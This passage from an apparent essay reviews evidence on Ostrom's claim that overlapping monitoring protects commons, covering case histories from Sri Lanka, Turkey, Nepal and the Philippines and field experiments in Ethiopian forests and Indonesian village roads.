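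A multiplier of 3 is large. Each extra euro of evasion leads to about 67 cents more, which leads to another 44 cents, and so on in shrinking amounts. Evasion would cascade only if each euro led to at least one more. Galbiati and Zanella inferred the effect from how much evasion varied between groups of different sizes, not from an experiment, so their estimate depends on having ruled out other reasons why neighbouring businesses might evade together.

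The simple formula leaves out much of what keeps Americans paying their taxes. Chassang and colleagues report that the US tax authority can audit fewer than 1% of returns a year, and that the penalty for negligently underreporting income is 20% of the unpaid tax. A taxpayer who is caught therefore pays 1.2 times the tax he tried to avoid. If the authority can audit 1% of returns, evasion should become profitable once more than 1.2% of taxpayers try it, and by that reasoning the system should have collapsed long ago. Employers' wage reports make much evasion difficult, and many people evidently pay for reasons other than fear of an audit.

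The formula also treats the gain from breaking the rule as fixed, but governments can sometimes change it. In *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates*, Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel evaluated an experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo that randomly assigned different tax bills to 38,028 property owners. They estimate that cutting the rate by about 34% would maximize revenue, because more people would pay. In the village, a 34% smaller gain would raise the tipping point from 50 to about 76. The Congolese result fits the formula, but it could also be because some owners wanted to pay and couldn't afford the full bill.

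The largest assumption is that people know their real risk. The social psychologist Tyler (2024) describes deterrence as a response to how likely people think punishment is. A farmer who hasn't heard that 60 of his neighbours are stealing doesn't know that the court is overloaded, and may keep waiting his turn. Kapon and colleagues say taxpayers may have responded strongly to empty writs because they never learned how rarely the office acted on them. They suggest that a tax office might benefit from slowing this learning, for instance by telling low-priority debtors less. In a commons, this would be hard to reconcile with Levi's account of compliance, in which honest people need to see that enforcement works.

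Research on natural resources offers little evidence of how many violations it takes to overwhelm enforcement. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* lists scarce resources among the obstacles to deterring people from breaking conservation rules, along with difficult detection, a lack of political will and offenders' ingenuity. That makes overload plausible in a fishery or a forest, but doesn't show how many violations would cause it. The fine books from Castellón show that officials there imposed about nine fines a week on average, but not how many they could have imposed in a drought.

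## Commons where enforcement failed and rule-breaking spread

In the last chapter of *Governing the commons*, Ostrom describes how she expected rule-breaking to spread once monitoring weakened. Somebody breaks a rule several times without getting caught, concludes that the monitoring can't be stopping others either, and breaks it more often. As violations increase and the resource deteriorates, others do the same, and compliance keeps falling until somebody improves the monitoring.

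A case fully fits her claim about overlapping checks only if one working check failed and violations then spread. Her chapter on failed and fragile commons is the obvious place to look for such cases, but rule-breaking can also become common because nobody ever built a check that worked, or because an outside authority disabled several checks at once.

### Too many nets at Mawelle

Paul Alexander spent two years in Mawelle, a village of about 300 fishers at the southern tip of Sri Lanka. Most of them fished from the beach with seines, nets half a mile long that could land a ton of fish in one haul. The beach had room for two nets at a time, so 20 or 30 nets would have been plenty. By 1971 the villagers owned about 100, and the average net was used seven times that year.

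Each net had a place in a rotation, and its owners couldn't use it until the crew ahead had used theirs. Although the village had three murders and 17 other serious assaults while Alexander was there, he never saw a dispute over the order of the nets.

The limit on the number of nets was much less successful. It came from a 1933 national law, and government officials were responsible for enforcing it.

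| Year | Nets | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 32 | The law limited each beach to its existing nets |
| 1945 | 71 | Officials had not enforced the limit |
| 1946 | 77 | After several petitions from fishers, an official agreed to a new limit |
| Early 1960s | 84 | A few owners had offered officials inducements to register extra nets |
| 1966 | 108 | Two faction leaders had used political contacts to add 24 nets |
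| 1971 | 99 | Rival factions had burned some of the nets |

Villagers had a strong reason to add nets even if nobody else did. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets, one share brought in 1/160 of the yearly catch. Two brothers who inherited a share together would get 1/320 each. If one bought a share in a new net instead, each brother would get 1/168, nearly twice as much, while every other shareholder lost about 5%. Fish prices also rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941, which made a new net more attractive.

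The number of nets could have grown from 32 to 71 without anyone losing trust in his neighbours, even though the growth looks like a cascade. It also isn't clear that a working check failed, since officials seem not to have enforced the 1933 limit at all.

The events of the 1960s come closer to Ostrom's sequence, because the 1946 limit had slowed growth to seven new nets in almost two decades. In 1964 an entrepreneur named David Mahattea asked the local member of parliament to let him build more nets. The district revenue officer refused at first, but gave in after four of Mahattea's followers turned up on registration day with borrowed nets. Another faction leader then backed an opposition candidate who had promised to allow further nets and who won the next election.

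The other fishers improvised a second check. One family owned shares in both net 1 and net 84. When net 84's turn came, they left it on the beach and launched net 1, which restarted the sequence before any of the 24 new nets could take part. This worked, and they did it again in the next cycle. But in 1966 the crews of net 1 and net 85 launched together and fought at sea. Mahattea had warned the police, who arrived in three jeeps and stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets joined the rotation.

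Mawelle briefly had a backup in the villagers themselves, but the government that had failed to enforce the limit also stopped them from enforcing it. The best explanation for what happened in the 1960s is therefore that an outside authority disabled one check after another.

Rule-breaking also did not spread from the limit on nets to the rotation. Mahattea's followers fought for a place in the sequence instead of ignoring it and launching whenever they liked. In Ostrom's comparison of her cases, Mawelle is the only failure that had working monitoring. Everyone could see the extra nets, but nobody with the power to remove them was willing to.

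### Two hundred unanswered reports at Kirindi Oya

The British completed the Kirindi Oya irrigation project, also in southern Sri Lanka, in 1920. It served about 2,500 acres. Local officers called *vel vidanes* could punish farmers who wasted water, and their share of the crop gave them a reason to get water to everyone's fields. But many neglected the job or favoured the big landowners to whom they owed their posts. According to John Harriss, whose fieldwork Ostrom relies on, the arrangement worked when a determined official from the Revenue Department supervised it, as one did in the early 1920s.

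In 1958 the national government tried to make the system more democratic by replacing the *vel vidanes* with elected secretaries, who had less power to punish and earned a fixed sum per acre, whether or not anyone farmed the land. The same reform ended the Revenue Department's responsibility for cultivation. The Irrigation Department was left with one overseer and two labourers to watch 11 major outlets and many smaller ones, under a technical assistant who looked after both banks of the river.

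By the mid-1970s there had been 200 reports of water theft, and nobody had officially pursued any of them. For about 15 years, farmers had been watering about 80 acres from an unauthorised channel that tapped the main canal and disrupted crops farther down. This theft must have started soon after the reform. The project's chief engineer concluded that "there is no law now".

Those 200 reports show that monitoring was still partly working. More watchers would have produced more reports, but the secretaries would have ignored those too. The secretaries had time to act, at least sometimes, because they regularly took farmers to court for not paying the acreage tax that funded the secretaries' own wages.

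Farmers often blocked a channel to force water into their own fields, and the neighbours who lost water did not censure them. Some disputes ended in violence. Two young technical assistants on other Sri Lankan projects told Harriss that they had let blatant offences pass because they feared assault. Even if they had acted, the offenders would have faced little punishment, because the police treated water offences as trivial and the courts imposed very light fines.

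Kirindi Oya fits the explanation that an outside authority disabled several checks at once. The 1958 reform weakened the officer who punished theft, gave him less reason to care about it, and removed the department that had supervised him. But enforcement had already been patchy for decades, so the government did not destroy a reliable system.

It's harder to say whether farmers stole because others did. Ostrom thought that flooding your own field was the only reasonable response when your neighbours could steal water without being punished. But a flooded rice field also needs much less weeding, and too much water does the crop little harm, so a farmer would gain from taking extra water even if everyone else kept to the rules. Harriss's evidence, as Ostrom reports it, doesn't include yearly counts of thefts, which might have shown them spreading from one canal to the next.

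Gal Oya, another Sri Lankan project, recovered from similar conditions. Its left bank was meant to irrigate 65,000 acres, but by the late 1970s silt had filled many of the channels and farmers and officials distrusted each other. A Sri Lankan research institute and Cornell University sent college graduates to live there and talk to every farmer along a channel. The graduates first helped small groups with a single job, such as mending a broken gate, and only later helped them form organisations of 12 to 15 farmers.

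In January 1983, 15 Tamil and 12 Sinhalese farmers spent three days clearing one channel together. They chopped through a tree root so thick that water had probably not reached the far end for about 20 years. In a later survey, 80% of farmers said channel clearing had been poor before the organisations existed, and 6% said it was poor in 1986. For 1985, 77% reported no conflict over water on their field channel.

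The graduates had no power to punish anyone, so the improvement at Gal Oya did not come from adding another guard or court. The improvement fits Levi's idea that people will cooperate when they can see others doing so. But the project was also repairing the canals, and farmers find it easier to wait their turn when they can expect the water to arrive. Ostrom still considered the new arrangements fragile because the farmers' rights had no firm guarantee.

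### Bodrum and Izmir

At Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, trawlers were supposed to stay at least three miles from the shore. The Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for the fishing rules but employed nobody to enforce them, so the job fell to the coast guard, the rural police and the Ministry of the Interior. Despite this nominal redundancy, the government rarely enforced the limit, according to Fikret Berkes, whose fieldwork *Governing the commons* draws on.

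Bodrum was a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s, when the government encouraged some fishers to build trawlers. The first trawlers made money, and others followed. By 1983, about 400 fishers were working from 122 boats. The total catch had stayed about the same, so each boat had to work harder for its share, and the larger vessels had begun travelling to distant shrimp grounds to make a living. A local cooperative had tried to settle conflicts between groups of fishers, but it no longer existed by 1983.

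Three enforcers gave no more protection than one would have, probably because they all served a government that was promoting the boats they were meant to keep out. The trawlers' violations apparently encouraged more trawlers. But much of the crowding was legal, because Turkey required fishers to have a licence but didn't limit the number of licences. A part-time fisher who arrived with the tourist trade wasn't necessarily breaking any rule.

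The Bay of Izmir, farther north, was just as crowded despite active coast guard patrols. The problem there was competition among some 1,800 fishers with 700 small boats, not trawlers. They were competing to supply a city of more than a million people, and their rival cooperatives had never agreed on who could fish where. No amount of redundant monitoring would have helped, because there was no such rule to enforce.

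The Californian failure Ostrom describes is similar. In 1966 the Mojave Water Agency went to court to settle who could pump how much groundwater across a huge area of desert. Residents disagreed so fiercely about the plan that the case was suspended in 1974. When Ostrom wrote, nobody had limited the pumping. In both Izmir and the Mojave, people failed to build a system of checks, so neither case shows what happens when one check in a working system breaks down.

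### National rules in Nova Scotia and Nepal

Port Lameron Harbour, Anthony Davis's name for a fishing village in Nova Scotia, had rules that nobody outside the village recognised. Its 99 fishers divided their waters into zones for different kinds of gear and enforced the boundaries themselves. In one incident, a man from a neighbouring harbour set his line across a local man's. The local man complained over the radio, and others listening joined in to support him. The outsider apologised, knowing they might otherwise cut his gear.

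The village also ended a larger breach of local practice. In 1975 four captains used federal subsidies to buy a type of gill net that got in the way of other boats. All four had got rid of the nets by 1980 because the rest of the harbour objected. Few others seem to have copied them in that time. Any fisher could object, so the village didn't depend on one guard to respond.

Ostrom called these arrangements fragile because the federal government treated the whole coast as open to everyone. Officials once froze the number of licences for herring gill nets without warning and threatened to punish anyone who used the nets without a licence. After protests along the coast, they backed down long enough for fishers to get licences. Ostrom predicted that the local rules would probably deteriorate if Canada kept imposing a single policy on the entire coast, but the local checks were still working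 when Davis studied them.

Many Canadians applied for fishing licences because they expected the government to restrict licences. In Newfoundland, the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, although Parzival Copes estimated that only 11,197 people were actually fishing. The applicants weren't breaking a rule, but they were rushing to claim a resource before others did, and the rush began with a change in what they expected from the authorities.

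Nepal's government nationalised privately and communally held forests to protect them, and villagers responded by systematically overusing forests they had previously controlled. The usual explanation, according to Messerschmidt (quoted by Ostrom), is that villagers felt they had lost control of the forests and distrusted the government's policy. In 1978 the government began encouraging the return of forests to the villages, with promising results for replanting.

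Nationalisation took away the villages' authority to make and enforce rules, so every local check lost its legal basis at once. A second guard or village court would have lost its authority too. The villagers' reaction is good evidence that people stop restraining themselves when they no longer trust the system, but weak evidence about what happens when a single check fails.

### What a case history can show about cause

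In Mawelle, Kirindi Oya and Nepal, an outside government removed or overrode local enforcement. None of these cases clearly shows what happens when one check fails while the others keep working. This may be because such failures seldom lead to a collapse, as Ostrom would expect. It could also be because a researcher who arrives after a collapse can document a new law much more easily than when a guard became lax.

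Case histories are most useful for establishing the order of events. At Mawelle, the number of nets grew after officials failed to enforce the limit, so overcrowding can't have caused the initial lapse. A detailed history can also show which rules survived. The rotation at Mawelle did, which suggests that the extra nets didn't destroy all respect for rules in the village.

A case history can't show what would have happened if enforcement had held. Mawelle's population grew by 70% between 1901 and 1931, before the limit existed, and fish prices rose soon after it was introduced. Under that pressure, a stricter official might only have delayed the growth in the number of nets. Enforcement also lapsed in Yamanaka without causing a collapse, and studying only failures can't show how often that happens.

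Copying is the hardest part to establish, because farmers who steal in the same dry month may all have dying crops. One way to tell is to record when each farmer first stole and what he knew about the others. Copied thefts should spread outward from the first visible ones, whereas thefts caused by drought should start at about the same time wherever the soil is driest. As Ostrom reports them, none of the field studies has records this detailed. Measurements from before and after a known date when enforcement stopped would also help.

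### When the patrols stopped

Enforcement in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park fell steeply in 1977. Mongabay's *Anti-poaching patrols paying off for safari wildlife in Tanzania* (2006) describes a study in which Hilborn and colleagues estimated poaching from the number of arrests per patrol. They concluded that the drop in enforcement led to a large increase in poaching and a decline in many species. After budgets and patrols grew again from the mid-1980s, poaching fell and the buffalo, elephant and rhinoceros populations began to recover.

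Arrests per patrol is an imperfect measure of poaching, and it may be least reliable when poaching is worst. If a patrol can bring in only three people a day, it will record three arrests whether there are three poachers nearby or 30. The measure would then understate the kind of overload that the tipping-point model predicts.

Young, Gerber and D'Agrosa questioned the study's conclusions in a 2007 letter to *Science*, *Wildlife Population Increases in Serengeti National Park*. They suggested that the end of a drought might have started the animals' recovery, and that community conservation programmes might then have reduced poaching. This is a reasonable doubt about what caused the recovery, but it does less to explain why poaching rose after 1977.

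If Hilborn and colleagues are right, poaching in the Serengeti increased when the risk of arrest fell, but this could happen without poachers influencing each other. The patrols were also protecting the park from people who had no right to hunt there, so the case differs from one in which a group of users keep a promise to one another.

In 1974 a municipality in the Philippines closed a quarter of the coral reef around the small island of Sumilon to fishing, and a caretaker guarded the closed part. About 100 fishers kept using the rest of the reef. In 1984 voters elected new mayors who didn't support the reserve, and the protection ended. For about two and a half years people fished there intensively, sometimes with explosives.

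In *A long-term, spatially replicated experimental test of the effect of marine reserves*, Alcala, Russ and colleagues compared Sumilon with Apo, an island where a smaller reserve stayed closed from 1982 until at least 2001. A diver counted fish in the same type of plots, six inside each reserve and six outside, on 14 occasions between 1983 and 2001. The researchers also compared estimates of the fishers' catches.

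At Sumilon, the weight of the main food fish inside the reserve had fallen by 42.7% by 1985. Catches from traps and gill nets fell by 40%, even though fishers could now use the whole reef. Protection returned in 1987, lapsed again in 1992 and came back in a weaker form in 1995. By 2001, the fish stock in the reserve and the catches had each risen by about 27% from their lowest points.

On Apo, residents maintained the reserve. EcoTipping Points, a website that collects environmental success stories, reports that 14 families founded it and took turns at guard duty, and that one person on the beach could watch the whole area. If one family had neglected its turn, another would soon have been on duty. At Sumilon, by contrast, a single political decision ended protection.

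The two islands differed in more than the number of guards, so comparing them gives only uncertain support for Ostrom. Russ and Alcala (1999), in *Management histories of Sumilon and Apo Marine Reserves, Philippines*, attribute Apo's success to community support that people there had actively maintained for 16 years. At Sumilon, support rose and fell with local politics. Apo's rotating guard duty may have been a result of its community support and not the reason the reserve survived.

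Alcala (2017) recalls that an assistant, Lintoy Cimafranca, stayed on Sumilon throughout the collapse, recording the fishers' catches from 1976 to 1986. His records helped to show how much the fishers lost. As at Kirindi Oya, information about what people were taking was still available after the will to act on it had gone.

The Sumilon study measured fish but did not measure compliance. The municipality had lifted the ban, so most people who fished in the reserve after 1984 may not have been breaking a local rule. The results show how quickly a resource can decline after an authority withdraws protection, but not whether the first people to fish in the reserve led others to follow or everyone went in because it had opened.

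On a river in the Amazon, people took fewer turtle eggs in a year without enforcement patrols than in two years with them. *Community involvement works where enforcement fails* reports that they harvested 55% of nests in 2015 and 67% in 2016, although patrol effort more than doubled between those two years. In the year without patrols, they harvested 26%. The study credits community-based management of the nests for the improvement. Ostrom would expect this result if local people were doing the job meant for the patrols. But the patrols seem to have deterred hardly anyone, so this case is a poor test of what happens when a working check is removed.

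## Whether extra layers of monitoring improve outcomes

The history of a collapsed commons can't show whether a second check would have saved it, so some researchers have compared many commons, including failures, to see whether the successful ones had more monitoring. Others have added a layer of monitoring in randomly chosen communities and measured what changed.

### Counting design principles in 69 commons

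Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, compared 69 cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries) from a 2010 review by Michael Cox and colleagues. Cox's team had found that each of Ostrom's eight design principles was individually associated with success. They had also split three of the principles in two, making 11. In the version that Baggio and colleagues used, one of these pairs is monitoring and "monitoring the monitors", which means checking that guards do their job.

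A case counted as a success only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users had no serious trouble with conflict or mistrust. By this standard, 39 commons succeeded and 30 failed. The successes had 8.7 of the 11 principles on average and the failures had 4.3. Among commons with fewer than six principles, 30% of the irrigation systems, 20% of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Among those with more than nine, the figures were 86%, 83% and 100%. (Elsewhere in the paper, Baggio and colleagues write that every case with 10 or 11 principles succeeded, which doesn't match these percentages.)

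The commons with more safeguards did better, but this may not be evidence for redundancy. Suppose a commons can have either, both or neither of two checks.

| Checks in place | Result if either check is enough | Result if a commons needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Fails |
| Only the first | Succeeds | Fails |
| Only the second | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If each row has the same number of commons, successful commons in the middle column, where one check is enough, average 1.33 checks and failed ones average zero. In the right-hand column, where the checks are complementary (each does a different job and a commons needs them all), the averages are 2 and 0.67. The gap is 1.33 in both cases, so a higher average among successful commons fits complementarity as well as redundancy. To tell the two apart, we need to know what happened to the commons that had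 only one check.

Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that go with success or failure. They found four combinations that led to success, and these typically included nine or ten of the 11 principles. No principle was enough alone. The principles seem to complement each other more than they serve as backups, because a commons with several spare safeguards should be able to do without more than one or two of them.

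The failed commons are harder to interpret because they tended to lack four principles at once: rules suited to local conditions, benefits in proportion to contributions, monitoring of the monitors, and graduated sanctions. A commons might fail this way because the principles can substitute for one another and it had none of them, or because it needed all four.

However, most of the principles can't replace one another. Even when water is divided fairly, a guard may still be needed to catch thieves, and the guard can't correct an unfair division. Monitoring water users and monitoring the guards are more closely related, but someone who checks on a guard is there to get the guard back to work and may never see a theft.

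There is one hint that some principles can substitute for others. In both irrigation and forestry, one successful combination included every principle except nesting inside larger organisations, and another included every principle except users' say in changing the rules. Together, these imply that a commons needed the other nine principles plus either of these two, which is the pattern redundancy would produce. But neither is a check, and it is hard to see how belonging to a federation would do the same job as voting on the rules.

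These combinations come from only 27 cases, because the method needs complete information on every principle. In 17 of the 69 cases, including 13 of the 20 fisheries, coders could not tell whether anybody monitored the monitors. Baggio and colleagues reran the analysis on all the cases, first treating every unknown principle as absent and then as present. The combinations changed, and the researchers warned against relying on any one of them. One of the original four didn't require monitoring, which probably has more to do with the small number of cases than with how to run a commons.

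Missing information also affects the two averages. They appear to include a principle only where coders found it, so one that the original fieldworker never mentioned counts as absent. If fieldworkers described the institutions of successful commons more fully, part of the gap between 8.7 and 4.3 comes from that fuller reporting.

Each case also describes a commons at only one point in time, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a single check fails. A commons with all 11 principles may never have lost a guard, and one with four may have lost several safeguards after its decline had begun.

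### Enforcement in forests

Researchers have better data on forests because the International Forestry Resources and Institutions programme (IFRI) has used the same methods to study forests and their users in several countries since 1992. *The importance of rule enforcement to local level forest management* (2003) used IFRI data on 172 user groups to compare regular monitoring and sanctioning with other factors that might keep a forest in good condition. Monitoring and sanctioning tended to matter more. Gibson, Williams and Ostrom also emphasized the importance of local enforcement in 2005.

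Chhatre and Agrawal (2008), in *Forest commons and local enforcement*, studied changes over five years in 152 forests in nine countries. Of these forests, 47% deteriorated and 37% regenerated. Forests with stricter local enforcement were more likely to regenerate, even after allowing for the size of the forest, the number of users and how much they depended on it. For forests that supplied much of their users' firewood, the estimated chance of regeneration was over 60% with strict enforcement and under 20% with none.

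Enforcement also seemed to work better alongside other kinds of cooperation. At a medium level of enforcement, a forest where users planted saplings and cleared debris had a better than 50% chance of regenerating, compared with 25% for a forest where they didn't. Planting and guarding complement each other because planting provides new trees to protect, and guarding stops people from cutting them before they grow.

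Neither survey shows whether several layers of enforcement are better than one. Chhatre and Agrawal rated the strictness of enforcement from 0 to 5, so a village with one diligent guard could score higher than a village with a guard, a committee and a court that all neglected their work.

Good forests could also lead to good monitoring. People have more reason to guard a forest if they expect to benefit from it. In *Monitoring and sanctioning in the commons*, Coleman and Steed (2009) found that, across 100 forests in 14 countries, a right to harvest part of the resource was an important predictor of local monitoring and sanctioning. A village with the right to cut some of its forest might hire a guard because the forest is already thriving.

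Some villages may also just be better organised. In *Drivers of compliance monitoring in forest commons*, Epstein, Gurney and colleagues analysed 177 forest user groups and found that groups were most likely to monitor compliance if they had designed their own rules. Larger groups also monitored more, as did groups either close to or far from markets for forest products. A group that can agree on its own rules can probably also agree when to plant and whom to trust, and its forest might do well even without the guards.

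For outside monitoring, the bias could go the other way. Coleman and Steed found more outside monitoring where more aid agencies and charities were active. If those organisations choose forests that are in trouble, outside monitoring will look harmful even if it helps.

### Inspecting the leaders in Ethiopia

An experiment avoids these problems by assigning extra monitoring to communities at random. *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management* (Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues, 2023) describes one in the Adaba-Dodola forest in southern Ethiopia. The government had divided the forest among 132 groups of up to 30 households. Each group could use and sell forest products if it paid rent and protected its block, typically about 360 hectares.

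These groups already had one layer of monitoring. Every member had to join patrols, which the group's leader organised and took part in. Thieves could expect to lose what they had taken and pay a fine. But the leaders usually came from the local elite, and some sold forest products on the side or kept income that belonged to the group. Nearly 70% of the groups had no committee to monitor the leader. The government's forest agency was supposed to oversee the groups, but its experts hadn't visited some of them for years.

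The researchers and the agency randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions:

- In 33 groups, members elected a monitoring committee, and the organisers of the experiment trained it. The committee inspected the forest and the accounts, then reported to all the members, who voted anonymously on whether to praise, reprimand or dismiss the leader.
- In another 33, government experts carried out a similar inspection, and the agency's management could dismiss the leader.
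- In 32, government experts inspected in the same way, but the agency gave the three best leaders a solar panel worth $60 and didn't threaten the others with dismissal.
- The remaining 34 carried on as before.

The agency randomly assigned its experts to groups for each visit to reduce the chance that an expert would collude with a leader. About two and a half years after the programme started, foresters counted young trees of the kinds that local people cut for firewood, charcoal and building.

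| | Young trees per hectare, compared with no added monitoring | Leader's days on patrol | Ordinary members' days on patrol | Leaders replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added monitoring | (31.6 trees) | 54 | 48 | 1 |
| Government, with dismissal | +16.8 | 71 | 66 | 9 |
| Government, with rewards | +7.5 | 60 | 61 | 2 |
| Community committee | +5.3 | 52 | 55 | 6 |

Only government inspection with the threat of dismissal had a statistically significant effect on the number of trees, raising it by about 53%. It also raised the number of patrol days people reported, by about 30% among leaders and about 38% among ordinary members, compared with groups without added monitoring. Members may have followed their leader's example, or leaders who patrolled may have found it easier to insist that others did too. Kahsay and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the same groups, in which government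 monitoring raised members' incomes but community monitoring did not.

The second layer therefore improved the forest at least partly by making the patrols work harder. The inspectors checked on the people who ran the patrols and did not stand guard at night themselves in case a patrol missed a thief. Their role fits the part of Ostrom's argument about one layer repairing another, rather than the part about having a spare guard.

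The results from the community committees fit less well with Ostrom's view that users could watch their guards and easily get rid of a bad one. Members had training, a written report and a secret ballot, and six leaders lost their posts. Yet leaders under this scrutiny spent no more time on patrol than leaders without it. Members did patrol more, but this didn't clearly improve the forest. Kahsay and colleagues suspect that ordinary members were reluctant to punish powerful people they caught stealing. They also point out that a committee set up by outsiders may work less well than one villagers developed themselves, as Ostrom's users did.

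The experiment's estimate for community monitoring, 5.3 extra trees per hectare, is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +19, which includes no effect but also an effect as large as the one for government inspection, so the experiment did not show community monitoring to be useless. The estimate for rewards changes with the method of calculation. In simpler calculations that ignored local conditions and how many trees each block had in 2004, rewards seemed to add about 20 trees per hectare, more than the threat of dismissal.

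Results on other measures of the forest were weaker. None of the three programmes clearly reduced the number of tree stumps, which is odd if people were cutting fewer trees. The agency that carried out the inspections also supplied the forest data. Its foresters would have found it harder to skew a tree count in their employer's favour than a general rating of the forest's condition, but I would trust the result more if somebody else had counted the trees.

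The gains from government monitoring came mainly from groups that had earned little from their forest before the experiment. Government monitoring made little difference to the forest where members had earned more. Kahsay and colleagues take low earnings as a sign that community monitoring had been working badly.

A backup check should help most where existing monitoring is weakest. Suppose an extra inspector independently catches half of the thefts the village misses. If the village already catches 90% of thefts, he raises the total to 95%. If it catches only 20%, he raises it to 60%, a gain eight times as large. But a supervisor who gets idle patrols moving would also make the most difference where patrols were idle, so the same pattern would appear if the extra layer improved the village's own monitoring instead of backing it up. Kahsay and colleagues mention their analysis of this pattern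 only in passing, without giving the figures.

The experiment didn't include a group with both a community committee and government inspectors. The researchers had only 132 groups, so they left out some combinations to keep each condition large enough to give a useful answer. Every group kept its own patrols, however, and Kahsay and colleagues stress that they tested government monitoring as an addition to community management. They also warn that government monitoring could erode members' motivation if the government handled it badly.

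### Six trials of community monitoring

*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) pooled six randomised trials from six countries. Each trial encouraged residents to monitor a shared forest or water supply, and the researchers had agreed in advance to run the trials in similar ways. A brief of the same title from EGAP, a research network, reports that community monitoring significantly reduced use of the resource. Users also knew more about how their community managed the resource and were more satisfied with it.

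Kahsay and colleagues report that monitoring had a modest overall effect, with large differences between places. In the Peruvian Amazon, indigenous communities that received training, incentives to patrol and satellite alerts about forest clearing lost 37% less tree cover. In Liberia and Uganda, monitoring had no detectable effect on deforestation. Forest loss in the Ugandan communities rose in areas that the monitors didn't cover, so some people may have moved their cutting elsewhere, which extra monitoring of the same areas would not have prevented.

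Monitoring also depends on people being willing to do it. Communities in five of the six places widely adopted it. But *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* describes a field experiment in Ceará in which few of the 80 communities offered a monitoring programme took it up, despite careful preparation. Uptake was lower where the leaders or the wider community found it hard to coordinate. The badly organised villages that most need a backup may therefore be the least able to run one.

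These trials provide less evidence about redundancy than their number suggests, because in much of this research community monitoring was probably the first organised check on the resource. The Ceará communities had not been monitoring their groundwater, and only one of the six pooled trials, in Costa Rica, involved formally established groups of users. The results support having some monitoring, but they don't show how much a second layer would add.

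### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested two kinds of extra monitoring at the same time across 608 villages in Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,800. The officials in charge faced a temptation similar to that in a fishery, because they could keep what they stole while the whole village put up with a worse road.

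Several checks were already in place. The money arrived in three instalments, and officials had to account for their spending at a public meeting before they could collect the second or third. Project engineers and managers supervised the work, a complaints office investigated allegations, and government auditors visited about 4% of projects. Limited attendance weakened the meetings as a safeguard. Only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually came, and most belonged to the village elite. Villagers considered it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided whom to invite.

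Olken told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project and would read out the results at a village meeting. Separately, he chose some villages to receive 300 or 500 invitations to each accountability meeting. Others received the invitations with an anonymous comment form, and a member of the research team read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

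To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what officials said they had spent. He also built four short test roads, where he knew nobody had stolen anything, to find out how much material is normally lost during construction.

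In villages promised an audit, 19.2% of road spending was missing, compared with 27.7% in villages that were not. One of Olken's three methods of estimating the difference gave only 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But all three methods gave a reduction of about nine points when he included culverts, retaining walls and other small works.

The threat of an audit seems to have been enough. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction, but visited the others only after engineers had measured their roads. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. This matters for Ostrom's argument because it suggests that a check can protect a village before anyone is caught, provided people believe the check will happen.

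The invitations and comment forms did much less. Attendance at the meetings rose by about 40% and villagers discussed corruption more openly, but neither measure significantly reduced missing spending overall. The details are more encouraging:

- Invitations reduced the amount missing from wages, though not from materials. Workers had a personal reason to make sure they got their pay, whereas anyone who spent an evening checking the gravel was doing everybody else a favour. Materials made up about three-quarters of the cost.
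- Comment forms reduced theft in some cases, but only if schoolchildren took them home. If the forms went through village officials, the officials could pass them to their own supporters.

Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money disappeared. The auditors found fault with 90% of the projects, but mostly over procedure, such as missing receipts or a badly run tender, which was rarely enough to prosecute anyone. The village had almost perfect monitoring, but punishment also depended on enforcement, which was very weak, so most of the remaining protection had to come from embarrassment and the next election.

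Elections do seem to have helped. Among village heads who faced one within two years, Olken estimated that audits reduced missing spending to about 6%. Voters could remove a village head who misused money, but they could not easily detect the misuse without auditors, who could not easily remove him themselves. Olken suggests that audits and electoral punishment may complement each other.

In villages that expected an audit, more of the road jobs also went to project officials' relatives. The auditors didn't check who was working on the road. Some of those relatives may have been good workers, but officials may also have replaced some of the theft with favours, which a second auditor with the same checklist would have missed too.

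Because Olken assigned the two kinds of monitoring independently, his experiment has the structure that the Ethiopian one lacks:

| | No promised audit | Promised audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 114 villages | 93 villages |
| Invitations, with or without comment forms | 211 villages | 190 villages |

Comparing these four groups could, in principle, show whether one layer backs up the other. Suppose that audits alone and better meetings alone each cut missing spending by eight points. Together they should cut it by less than 16 points if they back each other up, because each would catch some of what the other would have caught anyway, and by more than 16 if each makes the other more effective. Olken's main estimates assume that the effects add up, so they can't distinguish between these two cases. The extra participation also didn't work well enough on average to be much of a backup.

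### Switching off a check that works

In both Ethiopia and Indonesia, extra monitoring helped most when it came from a government agency outside the village. The agency examined the people in charge, who could lose their posts in Ethiopia, or their reputations or the next election in Indonesia, if it found a problem. Extra scrutiny by villagers did less, probably because they had to challenge people with power over them. A Valencian farmer watching the man ahead of him in line has an easier job, since they are closer to equals and the farmer wants his own water. The Javanese workers who checked their own wages were in a similar position.

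I would therefore put more faith in a second layer that doesn't depend on the same local leaders as the first. But this is based on only two experiments, and the agencies in both were at least reasonably honest. Olken had worried that auditors might take a share of the money, though their reports agreed fairly well with his own engineers' findings. Officials elsewhere may not report as accurately.

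All of this evidence is about adding monitoring, whereas Ostrom's claim is about losing it. None of these studies removed one of two working checks from a community. They also measured trees, resource use and missing money at particular times, not whether one person's violation led to another's.

A direct test would start with villages where guards and neighbours both regularly catch thieves. For a few months, a researcher would suspend the guards in some villages, suspend neighbours' right to bring accusations in others, suspend both in a third set and leave the rest alone. If Ostrom is right, theft should stay low as long as either check remains and spread only where both are suspended. If suspending either check alone raises theft, the villages needed both.

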